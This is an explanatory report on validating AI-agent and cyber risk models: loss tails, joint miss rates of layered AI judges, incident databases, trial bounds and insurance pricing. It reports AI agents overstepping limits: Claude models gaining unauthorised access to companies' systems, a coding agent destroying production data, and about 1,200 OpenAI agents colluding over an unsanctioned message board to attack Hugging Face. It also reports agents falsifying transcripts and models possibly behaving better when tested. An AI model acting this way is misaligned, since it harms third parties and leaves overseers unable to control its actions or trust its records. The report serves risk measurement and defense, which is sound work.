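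In the running example, if m is $3,333 and a is 1.2, the average breach still costs $20,000, but half of all breaches cost less than $6,000, and the costliest 1 percent account for 46 percent of losses. If the company correctly predicts exactly 21 breaches every year, its expected annual loss is $420,000, but its loss in a typical year is about $240,000. About one year in 16 includes a single breach that costs more than $420,000, and about one in 45 includes one above $1 million.

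Past data will usually make such a company too optimistic. After ten years and 210 breaches, its average cost per breach so far will typically be about $14,000, because the rare breaches that pull the true average up to $20,000 probably haven't happened yet. The true average is also very sensitive to a. If a were 1.1 instead of 1.2, with the same smallest loss, the average breach would cost about $37,000. Few companies have had enough breaches to tell those two values of a apart.

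Shaffer and Voicu warn that the log-normal distribution, which many risk models use for losses, understates the extreme tail. Claims data can help to choose a better curve, but they include only insured losses, and open claims contain estimates or placeholders. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), which studied 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each led to claims, from catastrophes down to smaller "kittens", therefore ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims it had from each year. All four catastrophes were in the top ten, so the number of victims is a reasonable guide to which events were worst. Four catastrophes are still a very small sample for estimating how bad the next could be.

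Large events also break the assumption that policyholders' losses are independent. At-Bay associates a single widely used device with a 53 percent surge in ransomware claims. A weakness in a popular AI model could similarly affect many companies, and a loss model fitted to years without such an event would leave out that risk.

### Which inputs these records can check

| Input to a layered model | Data that can check it | Main difficulty |
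|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Exploit records and security alerts | Undetected attacks, and attempts aimed at other companies |
| Number of losses | Claims and incident reports | Small, uninsured and unreported losses |
| Size of ordinary losses | Claims | They cover only the insured part |
| Size of the largest losses | Records of catastrophes | Very few cases |
| Effect of one control | Claims matched to earlier control records, or random trials | Differences between firms |
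| Miss rate of one layer | Simulated attacks | Logs leave out what the layer missed |
| Joint miss rate | The same attacks run through every layer | Breach records leave out the attacks that failed |

Breach records are least useful for estimating the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that get past every layer, because they contain only those attacks. Twenty-one breaches a year could mean 200 attacks and a joint miss rate of 10.5 percent, or 2,000 attacks and a rate of about 1 percent. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the value of an extra layer may differ, and an analyst can't tell from the claims file which case applies.

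A company could record every layer's verdict on live traffic, even after one layer has blocked an action. For any two layers, it could then count the attacks that both caught, those that only the first caught, and those that only the second caught. Multiplying the two "only one" counts and dividing by the "both" count gives an estimate of how many attacks both layers missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals they never saw. But the method assumes that the two layers catch attacks independently, which is what the company wants to test.

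The ecologists' formula gives an estimate that is far too low for Yang's data. Of 560 harmful actions, the Haiku and Opus judges both caught 471, and each caught 30 that the other missed. From these counts, the formula estimates that both judges missed the same 30 × 30 / 471, or about two, actions. Both actually missed 29, which Yang could count only because the test began with a labelled list of every harmful action.

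## What AI incident records can test

Nobody has a complete list like Yang's of the harmful actions AI agents take in ordinary use. Public databases cover only AI failures that somebody noticed and reported, so although they are good evidence of what can go wrong, they can't reliably show how often it does.

### What the databases count

The best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and a monitor run by the OECD. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database, a 2025 case in which a coding agent reportedly destroyed a company's production data. The database had therefore numbered more than 1,100 incidents by then, but a count like this can't show whether agents are becoming safer, because it doesn't account for how many are in use. If reported incidents double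 from 100 to 200 while the number of agents in use grows from one million to four million, the rate of reported incidents per agent halves.

Entry rules also leave out much of the data a security model needs. The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes how Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. According to an AI-generated note, the event counts as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential". If the last layer of defense stops an attack, there is no such harm, but a builder has to count those attacks to calculate a miss rate.

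Some incidents come to light only because somebody looks for them. Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and found that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. If the company hadn't looked, a database that relied on reports from victims might have recorded none of these incidents.

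This case is unusual because the number of test runs was reported, so an incident rate can be calculated. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. Three incidents is a rate of about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 6 if the runs were independent.

Even so, the rate is hard to apply to anything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. The incidents therefore don't give a miss rate for those safeguards. The paper also says that a misconfigured third-party environment let the models reach the internet. If only 1,000 of the runs had that fault, the rate among them was 0.3 percent, about 140 times the overall rate. The three incidents also share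 a cause, which makes the range above too narrow.

### What a usable record would contain

According to The Decoder, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants incident investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also wants them to look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Testing a layered model requires a record with some further details. The table shows these details for an invented incident in the running example.

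| Field | Example entry | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 200 attempts and 100,000 legitimate actions that year | Rates instead of counts |
| Versions | The judge model that actually answered | Whether earlier tests still apply |
| Layers present | Judge on, no limit on outside email | Whether a layer failed or was missing |
| Each layer's verdict | Judge allowed the action, rules would have blocked it | Joint miss rates |
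| Discovery | A customer complained nine days later | How many incidents stay hidden |
| Loss | $20,000, of which $12,000 was staff time | Cost per success |
| Cause | The same trick as two earlier incidents | Common-cause failures |

The company should fill in the same fields for attacks that it stopped, at least for a random sample of them.

Testing whether a layer prevents incidents requires knowing which systems had it, including systems with no reported incidents. Suppose that eight of ten reported incidents happened in systems without a judge. If 80 percent of all systems have no judge, incidents are equally common with and without one, so this count alone is not evidence for judges.

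Companies also need a reason to share such records. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted legal protection for organisations that disclose risks in good faith. The participants also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model.

### Validation without catastrophes

Better records of ordinary incidents wouldn't be enough to test models of catastrophic risk. The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues calls comparison with observed outcomes the standard way to show that a risk model is accurate. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the data would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent those catastrophes.

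Past incidents in related fields are only a partial substitute. Workshop participants said sources often disagree about the damage an attack caused, and that it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the human attacker's. As attackers adopt AI in ways nobody can see, it also becomes harder to know what attacks without AI would have looked like, which leaves less to compare against.

Workshop participants didn't settle on a validation standard, but they discussed several partial checks, including sensitivity analysis. Another check is whether the ranking of inputs stays stable when different experts supply the numbers. The ranking can use Shapley values, which measure an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could change.

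Suppose pessimistic experts think that attempts on the example agent could double and the judge's miss rate could triple. The expected loss would then rise from $420,000 to $2.52 million. Doubling the attempts adds $420,000 if it happens before the miss rate changes and $1.26 million if it happens after. The Shapley value for attempts is the average of the two, $840,000. The miss rate accounts for the other $1.26 million of the increase. If a second group of experts' estimates also make the miss rate the largest contributor, the company has some reason to work on the judge first.

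A stable ranking is still weak evidence, as Jackson and colleagues recognise. Both groups of experts answer questions about the same model, so if the model leaves out a way into the system, their answers can agree perfectly even though the model is wrong.

Partial validation tests one piece of a model against outside evidence. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI's help. Modellers can check their estimate for that step against the result, provided they do so before using the result to update the model. Such checks can be imprecise. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the 95 percent range for the improvement runs from about zero to 20 percentage points. Testing steps one at a time also doesn't show how they depend on each other. In the earlier Bayesian network, ignoring that dependence halved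 the predicted number of successful attacks.

Jackson and colleagues think it is more feasible to keep a list of each probability model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to watch for events that overturn those assumptions. For example, the 10.5 percent miss rate assumes a particular judge model and attackers who don't adapt. Participants generally thought that a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule alone wasn't enough. This method can show when a probability model has gone out of date, but not that it is right. Detecting an outdated model is easier than confirming that one is right, and often just as useful.

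### What zero successes can prove

Builders can run their own trials instead of waiting for incidents. If n independent attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a success. If a few trials succeed, showing this takes many more.

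| Successful attacks | Upper bound after 1,000 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.77% | 7,800 |

A company should plan for more than the minimum number of trials. A system with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the target, has only a 22 percent chance of producing no successes in 3,000 trials, so it will usually fail the test.

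How low the bound needs to be depends on the cost of a success. In the running example, a 0.3 percent success rate over 200 attempts a year, at $20,000 per success, gives an expected loss of $12,000 a year, so 1,000 clean trials would be enough for most purposes. If a success cost $100 million, the same bound would allow an expected loss of $60 million a year. Lowering that to $1 million would take about 60,000 clean trials.

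The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 attacks are ten attacks, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together. The company then has ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent.

Above all, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the test and to the system as it was when tested. Suppose that a year after 1,000 clean trials, one attempt in ten uses a new method that succeeds 18.2 percent of the time, the rate at which Gray Swan's newer attacker beat Opus 5 with probes. The overall success rate is then at least 1.8 percent, six times the upper bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. A similar problem arises when the model is replaced, because the trials tested a different system. Workshop participants also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves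 better in tests, even new trials will understate the risk.

### When incidents fall from 100 to 20

A company with a count of its own incidents may want to use it to measure a control. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, suggests a simple estimate of control effectiveness:

κ = 1 − (incidents after) / (incidents before).

In Dixon's example, a human approval process cuts an agent's unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8 and the company multiplies its risk by 0.2. Dixon presents this part of the framework as preliminary. The paper's experiment uses stock market data, so it doesn't test the estimate.

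Chance alone makes the estimate of κ uncertain. If incidents are independent, the 95 percent range is about 0.68 to 0.88. If they cluster enough to make the yearly count nine times as variable, the range is about 0.15 to 0.95.

The bigger problem is that the first year's count may be a poor estimate of the right comparison, which is the number of incidents that would have happened in the second year without the control.

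| What else happened | Incidents expected without approvals | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80% |
| The agent did half as much work | 50 | 60% |
| The agent did twice as much work | 200 | 90% |
| Incidents fell by 70% in similar departments without approvals | 30 | 33% |
| The first year was unusually bad and 60 is normal | 60 | 67% |

The last case is likely to be common, because companies tend to introduce controls after a bad year. Some of the improvement would then have happened without the controls.

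Once a person approves a harmful action, it is no longer unauthorised, so it drops out of the count. If reviewers had wrongly approved 70 of the 80 missing actions, the approval process would have prevented only ten harmful actions in 100. A company should therefore count harmful actions whether or not someone approved them.

Incidents can also fall sharply while most of the losses remain. Suppose 99 of the original 100 incidents cost $1,000 each and one cost $1 million. If the control removes 80 of the small ones, incidents fall by 80 percent but losses fall by only 7 percent. This matters for Dixon's framework, which multiplies 1 − κ by a measure of risk built on the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The framework's suggested weight for each category of risk is also its share of past losses, so a type of catastrophe that has never happened would have a weight of zero.

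### Insurance without AI claims

Insurers face the same shortage of data when they try to price cover for AI agents. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task separately, based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions. One price per model makes little sense because a deletion that is harmless in a test environment could be ruinous in a bank.

Xu and colleagues have no history of AI agent claims, so they use records of ordinary cyber losses for two narrower purposes. First, they sorted 10,037 incidents from a public cyber database into types of loss. About 93 percent involved exposed private data or secrets, and 27 percent involved disrupted operations. All but one fitted at least one of the framework's categories. They state that AI incidents need not occur in these proportions. The exercise shows that the categories cover familiar cyber losses, but it can't show whether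 agents will also cause other kinds of loss.

Second, they used 31 public cases to check that their range of losses was realistic. The cases range from an $812 award over wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot to the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company, with a projected cost of $2.3 billion. Such a wide range is a reason to plan for extreme losses, though it doesn't show how often they occur.

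The probabilities have to come from another source. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent changes a live database without a trial run. A formula with default settings estimates a 22.1 percent chance of failure from the agent's actions. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and an allowance for bad outcomes brings the premium to $12,324. If the true chance were 2.2 percent, the expected loss would be about $640. Cyber records can help check the $29,200, but checking the 22.1 percent requires experience with similar agents.

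The framework cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 by using the agent's actions, but the test used simulated customers whose failure rates and losses the researchers had specified. Experts accepted 295 of 300 economic labels on real coding tasks, which supports the labelling rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues describe their results as evidence about which policies work better than others, not as final insurance rates. Like the framework, a builder's model can sensibly take the size of losses from cyber data and leave their frequency open.

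### Two incidents as tests of model structure

A single incident can be decisive evidence against a model that gives an event zero or near-zero probability. Suppose a company is 90 percent confident in a model that gives an event a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, and 10 percent confident in one that gives it a 1 in 10 chance. If the event happens within a year, confidence in the first model should fall to about 1 percent. Two events from 2026 are useful tests of this kind.

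In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

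Lohn's models assume that attempts are independent and that attackers don't share what they learn. The incident showed that both assumptions are false for this system, which can greatly change the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making each one. If 700 agents work separately, there is about a 7 percent chance that at least one of them makes both. If they share what they find, the group has a 99.8 percent chance. Requiring a third, equally difficult discovery would cut the chance for separate agents to 0.07 percent but would barely affect the group's.

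The incident doesn't provide a general rate of collusion among agents. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Many others joined only because the message board already existed, so the 1,200 participants are closer to one event than to 1,200 independent events. The record also has gaps. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. An incident record is safer from tampering if the agent under investigation can't write to it.

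The second event, in October, concerns an attack route that a probability model might leave out. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The fullest account of both companies' statements is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that it had not reached customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the models' weights or Anthropic's AI code.

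Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. An accurate model of that software alone could still have missed the intrusion. Suppose a company estimates a 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in through its own software but leaves out a supplier route with a 10 percent chance. The true total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 percent, and halving the known risk lowers it only to 10.9 percent. A Stackelberg model would also predict the switch from one route to the other, if the modeller had included both routes.

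The 12-hour figure is an unreliable measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the days of failed attempts and comes from one team on one occasion. Detection is just as hard to judge. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, but Cathedral had already seen internal data by then. The companies also disagree about the incident's significance and whether Cathedral fully disclosed what it did.

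One incident in a year is weak evidence about the rate, since it is compatible with anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year. That range also assumes that the company started counting before it knew the result. But a company usually attracts attention because it had an incident, and if 10,000 companies each face a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will have an incident. To tell bad luck from a bad model, an analyst needs to know how many similar companies had no incident, a number that the public databases don't record.
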